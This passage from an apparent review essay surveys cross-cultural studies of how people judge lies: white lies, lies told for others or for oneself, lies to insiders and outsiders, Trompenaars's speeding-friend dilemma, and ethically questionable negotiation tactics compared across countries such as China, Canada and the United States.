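There is much less evidence from outside these countries. In *Social Honesty and Culture*, Joseph (2016) collected moral judgments from university students in Japan and the United States, with the Japanese distinction between *tatemae* (a person's public face) and *honne* (the private one) in mind. Nationality had a statistically significant effect, but so did some courses of study. The nationality effect shows that the groups differed, but it doesn't establish that the Japanese students were more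 tolerant.

The closest evidence for the Middle East comes from children. Shohoudi Mojdehi (2019), in *Cultural differences and moral evaluations of lie- and truth-telling*, compared 180 children in Iran with 180 Canadian and 60 Persian-Canadian children, all aged 5 to 11. The children in Iran rated both polite lies and falsehoods told as part of *taarof* (an elaborate Iranian system of courtesy) more positively than the Canadian children did. Given the results for older adults in China, these children may not keep their views for life. As with the servant's "not at home", it is also unclear whether a *taarof* offer counts as a lie, since both sides may know it is a formality.

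Mealy, Stephan and Urrutia (2007) found that young white Americans approved of polite lies more than young Ecuadorians did, which contradicts the standard prediction. There appears to be no comparable experiment with adults in Africa.

### Averages near the neutral point

Studies that directly measure moral approval of white lies find mild average ratings. In the three-country study, students averaged slightly above zero and older adults slightly below. An average near zero may mean that most people consider the lie neither good nor bad, or that approval and disapproval cancel each other out. Such canceling clearly plays a part in China, where the national average combines students who approved of white lies with older adults who did not.

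After controlling for age, country accounts for about 5% of the variation in ratings of white lies. Nearly all the remaining variation is between people of the same age group in the same country. Knowing whether a stranger was 20 or 70 would help more in guessing their view of Lin's answer to her aunt than knowing whether they came from China, Singapore or Canada, but the guess would still often be wrong.

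## Questionnaires comparing lies told for different motives

Other studies compare countries using one questionnaire with many short scenarios that vary why the speaker lies and who the listener is. Participants rate more kinds of lie than a vignette experiment usually covers, though in less detail. Their ratings show both how tolerant people in each country are overall and how they rank the lies. Suppose students in one country rate a lie told for a friend 5 out of 7 and a lie told for gain 3, while students in another rate them 4 and 2. The second group is stricter, but both rank the lies the same way.

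### Whether people lie for the same reasons

A questionnaire of this kind relies on people in each country recognising the motives in it. For *Toward a Pan-cultural Typology of Deception Motives* (2016), Levine, Vaqas Ali and colleagues asked 448 people to describe in their own words a lie they had told or been told. There were 169 people in Saudi Arabia, 118 in Guatemala, 81 in the United States, 51 in Pakistan and 29 in Egypt. The researchers used the answers to refine a list of motives meant to apply in all five countries: covering up a transgression, gaining a selfish advantage, avoiding someone, protecting someone, being polite, making a good impression, malice, and being funny.

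People can tell quite different lies for the same motive. *What kind of liar are you?* (Brown, 2017), a National Geographic article about the study, gives the example of covering up a transgression. People in Guatemala described hiding romantic infidelities, while Saudi participants most often reported breaking a social taboo by drinking alcohol or going to parties. A scenario about hiding a night of drinking could therefore involve serious wrongdoing in one country and something trivial in another, and the ratings would partly reflect attitudes to alcohol.

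The list shows which motives occur, but it doesn't measure how acceptable people find them. People are also more likely to remember dramatic lies than routine ones, so the accounts probably understate how often people lie to be polite. None of the five samples came from East Asia, the region most theories of culture and lying are about.

### Chinese and American students

Bai's doctoral dissertation, *Deception* (2000), compared 100 students at a private university on the US west coast with 100 at a public university in Tianjin, in northern China. The scenarios covered 18 combinations of listener (a parent, a friend or an acquaintance), what the lie concerned (resources, a relationship or self-esteem) and whether it was harmful or harmless. Students rated how acceptable the lie was, how likely they would be to tell it, how well it would succeed and how much shame they would feel.

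The Americans gave higher ratings on all four measures. They found the lies more acceptable and were more willing to tell them, the opposite of what one would expect if collectivism made people more tolerant of lying in general. The Chinese students said they were more likely to lie only when the lie was harmless.

That exception gives the harmony argument limited support. A harmless lie is not always a white lie, since a student who invents an excuse to borrow a friend's spare bicycle may hurt nobody but still be lying for personal gain. The exception also concerns what students said they would do, not what they thought was acceptable.

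Oddly, the students who found lying more acceptable also expected to feel more ashamed of it. The Americans may have tended to choose higher numbers, but that can't explain the whole pattern, because it should have raised their answers about harmless lies too.

Seiter, Bruschke and Bai (2002) compared how acceptable Chinese and American participants found deception for different motives and in different relationships. Kim (2008), in *Nunch'i and Deception*, summarises the result as showing that culture mattered in particular situations but did not have an overpowering influence. Chinese participants found deceiving a spouse out of malice almost three times as acceptable as Americans did, but found deceiving a teacher to make a good impression less acceptable.

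A ratio of ratings depends on where the scale starts, so "three times as acceptable" can make a difference sound larger than it is. Ratings of 1.5 and 0.5 on a scale starting at 0 have a ratio of three. If the same scale starts at 1, the ratings become 2.5 and 1.5, and the ratio falls to about 1.7. Both groups may well have thought the malicious lie very bad.

The harmony argument predicts neither difference. A malicious lie to a spouse damages one of the closest relationships, so people who put such relationships first should judge it especially harshly. A lie to impress a teacher is self-serving, and the argument does not explain why Chinese participants would judge it more harshly than Americans do. Respect for teachers might explain that result, but it is a more specific value than collectivism.

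Bai worked on both studies, so they may not be separate evidence. They almost certainly report different ratings, because Bai's dissertation had no scenarios about spouses or teachers. Some of the same students may have answered both questionnaires, but Kim treats the two as separate studies.

The 2002 article is more likely to share participants with *Deception and Emotion* (Seiter and Bruschke, 2007). Both papers include malicious lies and lies to spouses, and Bai helped with the later one. Until it is clear whether the samples overlap, it is safer not to count the 2007 results as independent confirmation of the 2002 results. In the 2007 study, students in China and the United States imagined deceiving friends, spouses, strangers and others, for reasons such as avoiding conflict or appearing better than they were, and rated how much guilt and shame they would expect to feel. Their ratings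 varied with motive, culture and relationship, but did not differ between men and women.

### Seven countries, mostly European

The largest of these questionnaires covered Estonia, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden. Cantarero, Szarota and colleagues (2018), in *When is a lie acceptable?*, analysed answers from 1,345 students, 169 to 211 in each country. Cantarero and Szarota (2017), in *When is a lie more of a lie?*, describe the 27 stories, which never used the word "lie". In one, a person who feels fine claims to have a fever to get out of helping someone. In another, an employee tells the boss that a colleague is in the toilet, when the colleague is actually late for work.

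The researchers sorted the lies by whom they benefited and by whether they concerned work or private life. In the combined sample, the order from most to least acceptable was:

1. lies for others in private life
2. lies for others at work
3. self-serving lies at work
4. self-serving lies in private life

"Lies for others" is a broader category than white lies. In one story, someone hides plans for a romantic evening so that their partner can go out with friends without feeling guilty. In another, someone falsely tells a supervisor that a colleague co-wrote a project, a lie from which the supervisor gains nothing.

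On a seven-point acceptability scale, participants rated lies for others 3.77 on average and self-serving lies 2.58. The midpoint is 4, so they leaned slightly against even lies for others. The setting made almost no difference overall, with averages of 3.15 for private life and 3.20 for work, but participants found lies for others more acceptable in private life and self-serving lies more acceptable at work. Participants in Ireland did not clearly distinguish between self-serving lies in the two settings.

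Cantarero and colleagues report that the beneficiary accounted for only 2% of the variation in ratings, which is hard to reconcile with the averages. The averages differ by 1.19 points, slightly more than the standard deviation of about 1.1 (a measure of how widely individual participants' ratings spread). A simple calculation from those figures gives about 23% instead of 2%. The published analysis may have adjusted for other variables, and the averages are easier to interpret.

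The results for each country suggest that people in all seven care whether a lie helps someone else. In each country, participants who thought the liars were more concerned with benefiting others also judged the lies morally better. The standardised coefficient, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect link, ranged from 0.30 in Estonia to 0.42 in Poland. In five of the seven countries, Cantarero and Szarota found no comparable pattern for how much the liar stood to gain. Participants seem to have minded a liar's gain less than the lack of any benefit to someone else.

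### Helpful lies seem less like lies

Participants also rated how far each statement was a lie, from 0% (definitely not a lie) to 100% (definitely a lie). Average ratings for individual stories ranged from 58% to 91%. The six lowest-rated stories were all about lies told to help others, and the seven highest-rated were all about self-serving lies. Three of the helpful lies scored below 50% in at least two countries.

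In 2001, Chinese adults refused to call modest denials lies. Students in Europe and Mexico also hesitated to call well-meant falsehoods lies, though they could answer on a scale instead of yes or no. The Chinese adults' answers may therefore reflect more than Chinese ideas of modesty.

Cantarero and Szarota think people first judge whether an act is good and then decide how much of a lie it was. Their data fit this order somewhat better than the reverse, but they acknowledge that their studies can't establish which comes first. Using the word "lie" can also affect the judgment. They cite an experiment by Cheung, Chan and Tsui in which children judged polite and altruistic lies more harshly when the researchers called them lies.

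### Lying for family and lying for oneself

The standard prediction is more accurate when researchers ask what people would lie about. In 1994 Aune and Waters compared American Samoans, whose culture they treated as collectivist, with people in the mainland United States. According to Kim, the Samoans said they would be more likely to deceive someone about a matter that concerned their family or another in-group, while the mainland Americans were more inclined to deceive when they felt the matter was private. These results do not imply that either group is more dishonest, since a Samoan who would lie to protect a cousin might truthfully answer a personal question that an American would lie to avoid.

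The University of Hawai'i research summarised by the National Communication Association found a similar difference between individuals. People with a strongly interdependent view of themselves were more willing to deceive overall, and more willing to do so for others than for themselves. People with a strongly independent view were more willing to deceive for their own benefit than for someone else's.

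This seems to conflict with the seven-country ranking, in which lies for others came well ahead of self-serving ones, but the questions were different. A person may consider lying for personal gain worse and still admit to being more tempted to do it. The research on self-construal is also less consistent than this example suggests. Kim describes a 2004 study by Kam that found a similar pattern in people's motives for deceiving, but also a 1995 study by Lapinski in which self-construal did not change how judgments of a message's honesty depended on who benefited from it.

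### How much motive matters compared with country

The clearest estimate of the effect of motive comes from an experiment in a single country. Cantarero and Szarota gave 117 Polish students four stories in which the liar acted either selfishly or for someone else's benefit. In their example, an employee falsely claims to be too busy for extra hours, either because the employee doesn't feel like working or because the employee wants the hours to go to a colleague who badly needs the money.

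Students rated how good the behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 7. The selfish versions averaged 2.55 and the helpful ones 4.12. The version accounted for 49% of the variation in these ratings and 10% of the variation in how far students considered the statement a lie.

By comparison, country accounted for about 5% of the variation in ratings of white lies among Canadians, Singaporeans and Chinese in the 2022 study. The percentages come from different designs, but since all three studies used seven-point scales, the gaps in average ratings give another rough comparison:

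| Comparison | Gap in average rating |
|---|---|
| Helpful against selfish versions, Poland | 1.57 |
| Lies for others against self-serving lies, seven countries | 1.19 |
| White lies in China against Canada and Singapore combined | 0.44 |

The gap between motives is roughly three times the gap between countries, though this may slightly exaggerate the importance of motive. Changing the beneficiary also changed the lie's effects on other people, so the Polish students may have been reacting to the consequences as well as the intention. The researchers also chose strongly contrasting motives, whereas Canada, Singapore and China may not be the countries that differ most. Still, the difference is large enough that knowing whom a lie helped would be more useful for predicting a stranger's opinion of it than knowing the stranger's country.

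The evidence that people find lies told for others more acceptable than lies told for themselves is strongest for students in Europe and Mexico. Overall tolerance of lying is much less predictable. Americans were more tolerant than the Chinese in Bai's comparison and more tolerant than Ecuadorians in Mealy and colleagues' comparison, but in the 2022 study the Chinese were more tolerant than the Canadians. In *Perceived Social Acceptability of Deception as a Function of Culture*, Parrott (2012) extended a questionnaire already used in China and the United States to Finland, an individualist country. The Finns' average ratings fell midway between those of the Chinese and the Americans.

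## Lies told for the group and lies told to outsiders

The seven-country questionnaire sorted lies by whom they helped but not by whom they deceived, though people may care about that too. Suppose that Rosa's cousin scratches a parked car, and Rosa tells the owner that the cousin was at home all day. She is protecting a relative whether the owner is a stranger or her grandmother, but in the first case she deceives an outsider and in the second a member of her family. If Rosa scratched the car herself and lies about it, the lie helps only her, whoever the owner is.

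| | The owner is a stranger | The owner is Rosa's grandmother |
|---|---|---|
| Her cousin scratched the car | Helps the in-group, deceives the out-group | Helps one member of the in-group, deceives another |
| Rosa scratched the car | Helps Rosa, deceives the out-group | Helps Rosa, deceives the in-group |

Someone who approves of lying to a stranger to protect a cousin may think that a cousin deserves protection from anyone, or that a stranger has little claim to the truth. A researcher who asks only about that case can't tell which belief explains the approval. Choi's story about a student who is late for work has this limitation, because the lie always protected a friend and deceived the manager.

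If people in collectivist cultures are more willing to lie for the cousin, as the standard prediction holds, they should also care more about whether the owner is a stranger or a grandmother. According to the National Communication Association, being moral in such cultures means protecting the image and welfare of the group's other members, and the grandmother is one of them.

This second prediction is about the difference between people's ratings of the two lies, not how tolerant they are overall. If people in one country rate the lie to the stranger 3 out of 7 and the lie to the grandmother 2.5, while people in another rate them 3 and 1.5, people in the second country distinguish more between outsiders and insiders, even though they are stricter on average.

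### Who is deceived

Mealy, Stephan and Urrutia (2007) asked Ecuadorian and white American college students about six kinds of lie told to in-group and out-group members: lies to flatter, manage the impression one makes, avoid conflict, raise another person's self-esteem, make oneself look grander, and get something one wants. A lie that raises someone's self-esteem is close to a white lie, and the last two kinds are self-serving. Flattery could be either, depending on whether the speaker wants to please the listener or get a favour.

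Students found it more acceptable to lie to the out-group than to the in-group. In both countries they also found lies meant to benefit others more acceptable than lies that mainly benefited the speaker.

Mealy and colleagues attributed the Americans' greater overall tolerance of lies to other differences between the groups. The Ecuadorians scored higher on uncertainty avoidance, which is discomfort with unclear or unpredictable situations, and on power distance, which is acceptance of unequal power. The Americans scored higher on independence. People who dislike uncertainty plausibly want to be able to rely on what others tell them. But the groups differed on all three traits, so comparing their averages can't show which trait mattered, or whether the cause was something else, such as religion.

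Mealy and colleagues report greater tolerance of lies to outsiders as a general finding. This is good evidence that students outside the usual East Asian samples distinguish between insiders and outsiders, but much weaker evidence that collectivism sharpens the distinction, because the main results do not include a wider gap among the Ecuadorians.

Humrich's (2014) student thesis at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, *Cultural influence on the acceptability of lying in an intergroup situation*, came closer to a direct test. Humrich gave 62 German and 66 Chinese students 12 scenarios containing white lies and self-serving lies. The person deceived had a typical German name in some students' versions and a typical Chinese name in others', so each student judged lies told either to an insider or to an outsider.

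The name did not affect how acceptable the students found the lies. They did judge white lies and self-serving lies differently, and the size of that gap varied by nationality, so the questionnaire could detect a cultural difference.

There are two reasons not to read much into the missing effect. First, a name is a weak cue. A German student who reads that somebody lied to a person called Wei doesn't learn whether Wei is a rival, a classmate or an old friend, and may hardly notice the name. Second, the sample was too small to compare the German and Chinese gaps reliably. If the students were evenly divided among the four combinations of nationality and name, Humrich would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the gaps only if it was about one standard deviation, which is very large for this kind of research.

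Two other Twente theses from the same year reached different results. Schmerge (2014), in *Acceptatie van liegen ten opzichte van groepscategorisatie*, found that people considered it more acceptable to lie to an out-group member than to an in-group member. Venhorst (2014), in *Is lying ever justifiable?*, told 85 people that they had a partner from their own group, another group or no group, and found that the partner's group did not affect how acceptable they thought lying was. But the partners were fictitious, and a check showed that the pairing had not influenced participants as intended, so Venhorst may have found no effect only because participants didn't see the partner as an insider or an outsider.

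The closeness of the liar to the person deceived is a stronger cue. In *Situational determinants of the acceptability of telling lies*, a 1997 article in the Journal of Applied Social Psychology, 180 women in their thirties judged lies to a best friend or to an acquaintance. The study varied the motive and the importance of the matter separately. Closeness, motive and importance all affected how the women judged the lies from their own point of view. As Rosa's example requires, the design changes the listener without changing the motive. However, an acquaintance is not necessarily an outsider, and the study did not compare countries. *Conflict in Roles* (Glac, Warren and Chen, 2012) used a similar contrast in a bargaining experiment with in-group or out-group partners.

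### A friend who was speeding

Much more evidence concerns who benefits from the lie. The best-known comes from *Riding the Waves of Culture* (Trompenaars, 1997), a business book written with Charles Hampden-Turner. They asked people in many countries to imagine riding in a car when the driver, a close friend, hits a pedestrian. The friend was driving at least 35 miles an hour where the limit is 20. Nobody else saw the accident, and the friend's lawyer says the friend may avoid serious consequences if the passenger testifies under oath that the car was going 20. Respondents were asked whether the friend has a definite right, some right or no right to expect this testimony, and then whether they would give it.

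The story comes from an American study, Stouffer and Toby's *Role Conflict and Personality* (1951). They gave students a questionnaire of hypothetical situations to find out whether some individuals consistently put personal obligations ahead of impersonal ones, and treated consistency across situations as a sign of personality. Trompenaars instead used the story to compare countries, calling people who put the rule first "universalist" and people who put the relationship first "particularist".

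He used two other dilemmas. In one, a newspaper critic has to review a bad restaurant that a close friend has put all her savings into. In the other, a doctor working for an insurance company examines a close friend and has doubts about one or two minor points. The table gives, for each of ten countries, the percentage of respondents he counted as putting the rule first.

| Country | Road accident | Restaurant review | Insurance doctor |
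|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 32 | not listed | 39 |
| South Korea | 37 | 45 | 44 |
| Russia | 44 | 47 | 29 |
| China | 47 | 50 | 57 |
| Japan | 68 | 55 | 64 |
| France | 73 | 63 | 54 |
| Czech Republic | 83 | 49 | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 91 | 58 | 60 |
| United States | 93 | 66 | 57 |
| Switzerland | 97 | 71 | 68 |

The differences are far larger on the road accident question than in the vignette studies. Of the 31 countries, Venezuela scored lowest and Switzerland highest. At least half of respondents put the rule first in every country except Venezuela, Nepal, South Korea, Russia and China. The ranking broadly fits the idea that people in collectivist countries will do more for a friend. Trompenaars also links rule-following to Protestantism, but mainly Catholic Ireland scored 92%, above Germany's 87%.

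The pattern is much less stable across dilemmas. Americans were 46 percentage points more likely than Chinese respondents to put the rule first on the road accident and 16 points more likely on the restaurant review, but there was no difference on the insurance doctor. The Czech score was 59 points lower on the insurance doctor than on the road accident, a larger difference than the 46-point gap between the United States and China. If a country had a fixed level of loyalty to friends, as Stouffer and Toby thought an individual might, its scores should not vary this much.

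Part of the reason may be that the dilemmas involve different acts. Testifying under oath to a false speed is plainly a lie. A critic who "goes easy" on a restaurant might write that the food is delicious or write mostly about the view, and a doctor can tone down a doubt by leaving it out. The dilemmas also differ in who is deceived, whether a court, the newspaper's readers or the doctor's own employer.

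Trompenaars suggests that loyalty to the employer explains why Japanese and Indonesian respondents became strict about the insurance examination. A company can also be an in-group, so group loyalty would in this case discourage people from helping the friend. This explanation fits Indonesia, whose score rose from 57% on the road accident to 65%. But Japan's score was slightly lower than on the road accident, and Japan moved up the ranking only because many other countries' scores fell further.

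Trompenaars's scoring also combines what people think is right with what they expect to do, and readers cannot work out either one from the published percentages. He counted respondents as putting the rule first if they thought the friend had no right to expect help, whatever they would do themselves, or if they thought he had some right but would refuse. He concludes that two-thirds of Venezuelans would lie to protect their friend, but the 68% not counted as putting the rule first include anyone who thought the friend had a definite right to expect false testimony, even those who would not give it.

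The dilemma also has no version in which the driver is a stranger, so a low score could reflect loyalty to friends, a relaxed attitude to false testimony in general, or distrust of the courts. Trompenaars himself asks what happens when the law becomes a weapon of a corrupt elite. A Venezuelan who would lie for a friend shows favouritism only if they would not do the same for a stranger.

Trompenaars's workshops suggest that people may respond to the same fact in opposite ways. A British participant wanted to know how badly the pedestrian was hurt before answering, because a serious injury would weaken her friend's claim to help. A French participant thought a serious injury would give the friend an absolute right to it. Trompenaars says this contrast between rule-minded and relationship-minded people came up repeatedly, but he offers it as an impression from teaching and gives no figures.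 Researchers could easily test it by describing the injury as minor to some respondents and fatal to others.

### Who answered the dilemmas

The respondents were not a cross-section of their countries. According to Global IQ's *Fons Trompenaars' Seven Cultural Dimensions*, a guide from a training consultancy, the original database held answers from about 8,841 managers in 43 countries, whom Trompenaars reached through his consulting work. The number of managers differed substantially between countries, and he has never published the counts in consistent detail. A Chinese manager whose firm hired a Dutch consultant in the 1990s may have had unusual experience of foreign business, and it is hard to know in which direction that would change the answer.

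The average sample was about 206 people per country. Even if the samples were random, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the order of Russia and China on the road accident question means little. The difference between China and the United States is much too large to be random sampling error, but it could still come from differences in which managers took part.

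Hofstede (1996), in *Riding the Waves of Commerce*, re-analysed the figures in the first edition of Trompenaars's book and could clearly confirm only two of its seven dimensions. He also doubted that the questions measured what Trompenaars claimed. Hofstede had a competing model to defend, but the scoring of the road accident dilemma partly supports his doubt. One of the two confirmed dimensions combined universalism with a second trait and correlated with Hofstede's own individualism scores. So the dilemmas probably do measure something that differs between individualist and collectivist countries, even if "loyalty to friends" is too simple a name for it.

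*The effects of culture and situational features on in-group favoritism manifested as deception* (Bessarabova, 2014) reports an experiment with Russians and Americans that does not rely on the consulting database. Bessarabova gave participants a hypothetical situation in which they could hide an in-group member's poor performance. She varied the importance of the lie's target and of the outcome, and compared how Russians and Americans justified deception. A majority of the Russians answered deceptively.

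This agrees with Russia's low score on the road accident, and it concerns lying about work, a choice people face more often than a request to give false evidence. But a majority among Russians doesn't by itself measure how far they differ from Americans. And because the person they could protect always belonged to the in-group, the experiment can't show whether they would have refused to cover for an outsider.

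### Lies for a class, a school or a country

A person may be willing to lie for a friend but not for a group, or the reverse. Trompenaars treats obligations to particular people and loyalty to a group as separate but related dimensions. The studies that deal most directly with lying for a group come from developmental psychology, and their participants were children and teenagers.

*Development of Cultural Perspectives on Verbal Deception in Competitive Contexts*, published in the Journal of Cross-Cultural Psychology, compared 180 white Canadian and 180 Han Chinese participants aged 8 to 16. They judged lies and truths that helped or harmed the speaker, or the speaker's class, school or country. The Chinese participants were less critical than the Canadians of lies that helped a group, and more critical of truths that harmed one. These judgments were more pronounced for larger groups.

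In China, the group for which people criticize lying least seems to change with age. In *Moral Evaluations of Lying for One's Own Group* (2015), 9- and 11-year-olds were least critical of lies for a class, 13-year-olds of lies for a school, and 17-year-olds of lies for a country. The 17-year-olds were also less critical of lies for any of these groups than younger participants were. This tolerance may not keep growing in adulthood, since older Chinese adults judge white lies strictly.

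Chinese children do not always favour the group, either. Sweet, Heyman and colleagues (2010), in *Are there limits to collectivism?*, told 374 children aged 7, 9 and 11 in China and the United States about characters who lied or told the truth about their group's wrongdoing. The Chinese children judged the lies more harshly than the American children. According to The Psychologist, a British psychology magazine, the researchers thought the Chinese children were responding to what they saw as a more important moral aspect of the situation. When asked why a character lied, children in both countries tended to mention what the character wanted for herself, such as winning, rather than concern for the team.

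These results probably differ because of what the group had done. Misleading a competitor to help one's school differs from covering up the school's misconduct, which loyalty to the group could even require admitting. Adults might make the same distinction, but there is little evidence on them. The road accident and Bessarabova's scenario concern an individual friend or colleague, and neither has a version in which the lie helps a school or a nation. Experiments in one country can't provide a cross-cultural comparison either. The Chinese preschoolers in *The influence of mutually beneficial and self-beneficial situations on the lying behavior* lied more readily when a lie helped a partner as well as themselves, but Canadian preschoolers might do the same.

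### Whether collectivists draw a sharper line

The evidence does not establish that people in collectivist countries distinguish more sharply between deceiving insiders and deceiving outsiders. Ecuadorians and Americans both found it more acceptable to lie to outsiders, and German and Chinese students made no distinction when a name was the only cue to group membership. There is better evidence that collectivism makes people readier to lie for a friend, because the road accident scenario, Bessarabova's experiment and the Korean comparisons all support this. Even this effect depends on the situation, since Chinese and American scores were identical in the insurance doctor scenario.

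Whether people are judging themselves or someone else may also matter. Cornell University's *Ethics of lying* describes four studies by Angus Hildreth and Cameron Anderson with nearly 1,400 participants. Some participants read about a man who had pledged loyalty to a group, pledged to be fair, or only promised to complete a study. He then either misreported his scores in a way that benefited his group or reported them honestly. The researchers put other participants in the same position and asked them to judge their own behaviour.

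People who had lied out of loyalty thought they had acted ethically, and people who had pledged loyalty but told the truth thought less well of themselves. Independent judges considered the loyal lies less ethical than honesty. Participants in vignette studies usually judge as outsiders too, so their ratings may understate how acceptable a loyal lie seems to the person telling it. Ratings could also differ between two countries because people in one identify more readily with the liar's group, even if both view loyalty the same way.

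A proper test would give all four versions of Rosa's lie to adults in several countries and compare the gaps. It would need a larger sample than Humrich's. If each person judged either a lie to an insider or a lie to an outsider, researchers would need about 500 people instead of 128 to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two countries' gaps. They would need fewer if each person judged both.

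## Judgments of deception in business negotiation

In business, people often bargain with strangers and stand to gain by misleading them. Suppose Anna is selling a used printing press and would accept $40,000, but tells a buyer she can't go below $50,000. Many negotiators regard such statements as a normal part of bargaining, even though the evidence so far suggests that most people would judge her harshly for deceiving an outsider for her own benefit. Someone who approves of what Anna said may be tolerant of lying, or may only think the buyer knows how bargaining works.

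### Bluffs and lies

*Fifty Shades of Deception*, by Gaspar, Methasani and Schweitzer, reviews research on how people judge deception in negotiation. People are more tolerant of lies about a reservation price, such as the lowest price a seller would accept, than of lies about material facts, such as the age of a machine for sale. This is partly because a price limit is somewhat vague even to the person who holds it, while a machine's age is not. People also judge faked emotions less harshly than false information. They find deception more acceptable when they see the negotiation as a contest or expect the other side to deceive them.

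Scholars disagree about whether bluffing is lying. According to Glac and colleagues, Carr argued in 1968 that bluffing was part of the business "game", and Carson later argued that it was not a form of lying. The buyer has good reason to be on his guard and may know that sellers exaggerate, but Anna still hopes he will overestimate her limit. Her bluff is therefore a lie under the traditional definition, unlike the servant's "not at home".

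### The standard questionnaire

Most cross-national studies of negotiation use the Self-reported Inappropriate Negotiation Strategies scale, or SINS. To develop it, Robinson, Lewicki and Donahue (2000), in *Extending and testing a five factor model of ethical and unethical bargaining tactics*, had MBA students on a negotiation course rate how appropriate 30 tactics were on a seven-point scale. They then used factor analysis, a technique that groups items whose ratings tend to rise and fall together. The final questionnaire has 16 tactics in five groups:

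| Group | Tactics | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional competitive bargaining | 3 | Pretending to be in no hurry, to make the opponent concede quickly |
| Attacking the opponent's network | 3 | Trying to get the opponent fired |
| Misrepresentation | 4 | Denying information from the opponent that is actually true |
| Inappropriate information gathering | 3 | Paying contacts to find out the opponent's position |
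| False promises | 3 | Offering future concessions that one does not intend to make |

Only some of these tactics require lying. All seven under misrepresentation and false promises do, more or less. But a negotiator can pay for information or open with an extreme demand without saying anything false, though paying for information may be worse than a bluff. *Oneself is more important*, a study of dishonesty and social class, kept only 12 of the items because the others did not describe obvious dishonesty. A total score for the whole scale therefore mixes tolerance of lying with tolerance of bribery and hard bargaining.

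The misrepresentation group also combines lies to different people. Two of its four items involve deceiving the opponent, and the other two involve deceiving the negotiator's own company about the talks. A loyal employee might be willing to deceive the opponent but not the company, and the group's average would not show that difference.

### Canada and China, tactic by tactic

Liu, Ma and Liang (2019), in *Personality Effects on the Endorsement of Ethically Questionable Negotiation Strategies*, gave the 16 tactics to 258 business professionals in Canada and 170 in China, all of whom were attending weekend university programmes. Participants imagined negotiating for something very important and rated each tactic from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). These are the averages:

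| Group of tactics | Canada | China | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking the opponent's network | 1.82 | 2.49 | 0.67 |
| Inappropriate information gathering | 2.41 | 2.95 | 0.54 |
| False promises | 1.96 | 2.40 | 0.44 |
| Misrepresentation | 2.11 | 2.42 | 0.31 |
| Traditional competitive bargaining | 2.78 | 2.87 | 0.09 |

Every average is below 3, the midpoint of the scale, so both groups leaned against all five kinds of tactic. The countries differed most over attacking the opponent's network and gathering information, and hardly at all over traditional bargaining. The differences between countries on the other four kinds of tactic remained after the researchers controlled for age, gender, education, work experience and personality.

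Lies came between these extremes. False promises had the lowest average rating in China and the second lowest in Canada, and misrepresentation was rated not much higher in either country. The Chinese participants were more tolerant of such lies than the Canadians, but they still disapproved. The two countries differed most over tactics that mostly require no lie, so comparing total scores would exaggerate their disagreement about lying.

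Liu and colleagues attribute the Chinese ratings of information gathering to *guanxi*, the networks of personal ties that people maintain partly through gifts and favours. One item describes befriending an opponent with expensive gifts and entertainment to learn their position. A Canadian may see this as a bribe, while a Chinese professional may see it as fairly ordinary business hospitality. In that case, their different ratings would reflect a disagreement about gifts rather than about honesty.

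Different expectations of bluffing do not explain the overall pattern well. If Chinese negotiators were more tolerant only because they expected more bluffing, the gap should be widest for inflated demands and feigned patience, where bluffing is most conventional, but it is narrowest there. Other tactics may have conventions of their own, however. Where people treat a contract as the start of a relationship, for example, they may take a promise of future concessions as a sign of goodwill. The questionnaire had no items on what participants expected of their opponents, so its results can't rule this out.

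The Chinese participants may also have avoided the low end of the scale. This would raise the lowest averages most, and the gaps between the countries do shrink steadily as the Canadian averages rise, except for information gathering. Canadians rated information gathering closer to the midpoint than false promises or misrepresentation, yet the two countries differ more on it. That difference is therefore the study's best evidence that the groups disagree about a particular tactic.

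Differences between the samples probably did not cause the gap. The Chinese sample was older, had more work experience and included more women. Women and more experienced people tended to give lower ratings in both countries, so the gap might have been slightly larger if the samples had been better matched.

Personality predicted ratings better in Canada than in China. Together with age, gender, education and experience, it accounted for 22% to 31% of the variation in ratings of each group of tactics in Canada and 8% to 20% in China. In both countries, more agreeable people were less tolerant of false promises and misrepresentation. Liu and colleagues think that Chinese negotiators adapt more to the situation and so rely less on their own dispositions. However, the personality scales were less reliable in China, which by itself would make personality look less important there.

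### Comparisons with other countries

Chinese participants have also been more tolerant of these tactics than people elsewhere. In Xiao and Ma's *Business ethics in Canada, China and Taiwan* (2015), a survey of more than 600 business students, both mainland Chinese and Taiwanese students considered the tactics more appropriate than Canadians did. The Taiwanese result makes a cause specific to the mainland, such as its recent market reforms, less likely. Canadian men were more tolerant than Canadian women of all five groups of tactics, whereas mainland men and women differed on only one. The size of the gap between Canada and China therefore depends partly on the proportion of women in each sample.

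Zhenzhong Ma worked on both of these surveys, but another team found a similar result when it asked about different tactics. Rivers and Volkema (2013), in *East–West Differences in “Tricky” Tactics*, asked 161 Chinese and 146 Australian participants about 24 tactics. Participants imagined selling an expensive turbine system for a company that would make a loss if the sale fell through. The Chinese participants found the tactics more appropriate overall than the Australians did, including misrepresenting information, making false promises and diverting attention. The researchers connect these three with the 36 stratagems, a traditional Chinese collection of ruses.

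The Chinese were more tolerant of some forms of faked positive feeling, such as pretended friendliness, but the evidence partly supported the idea that Australians were more tolerant of faked negative feeling, such as pretended anger. Pretended friendliness keeps a conversation pleasant, so the result for faked positive feeling fits the harmony argument better than the results for false promises do.

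These findings are the opposite of those from Bai's questionnaire about lies to parents, friends and acquaintances, in which the Americans were more tolerant. Bai's participants and the negotiators came from different populations, and the lies differed too. Even so, the contrast makes it hard to describe either country as simply more tolerant of lying.

The evidence from outside China and the English-speaking countries is less detailed. Volkema (1998), in *A Comparison of Perceptions of Ethical Negotiation Behavior*, asked current and future business professionals in Mexico and the United States about 17 tactics. The countries differed in how appropriate people found the tactics and in the gap between those judgments and what people said they would do. Appropriateness ratings alone could therefore be a poor guide to how Mexicans and Americans compare when they negotiate.

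Volkema later extended the research to nine countries. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, Hofstede's cultural dimensions and national income per person each helped predict how appropriate people found at least one of the five groups of tactics, or how likely they were to use it. Nine countries are too few to separate the effects of individualism and wealth with much confidence.

### Opposite results for cultures and individuals

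In *Culture and Deception in Business Negotiations*, Triandis, Carnevale and colleagues (2001) examined how collectivism relates to deception. They gave 1,583 people from eight cultures a scenario about an international management negotiation and measured how inclined they were to lie and offer bribes. They analysed differences between cultures separately from differences between individuals.

People from more collectivist cultures reported more deception, but they also reported stronger guilt, shame and disgust after deceiving someone.

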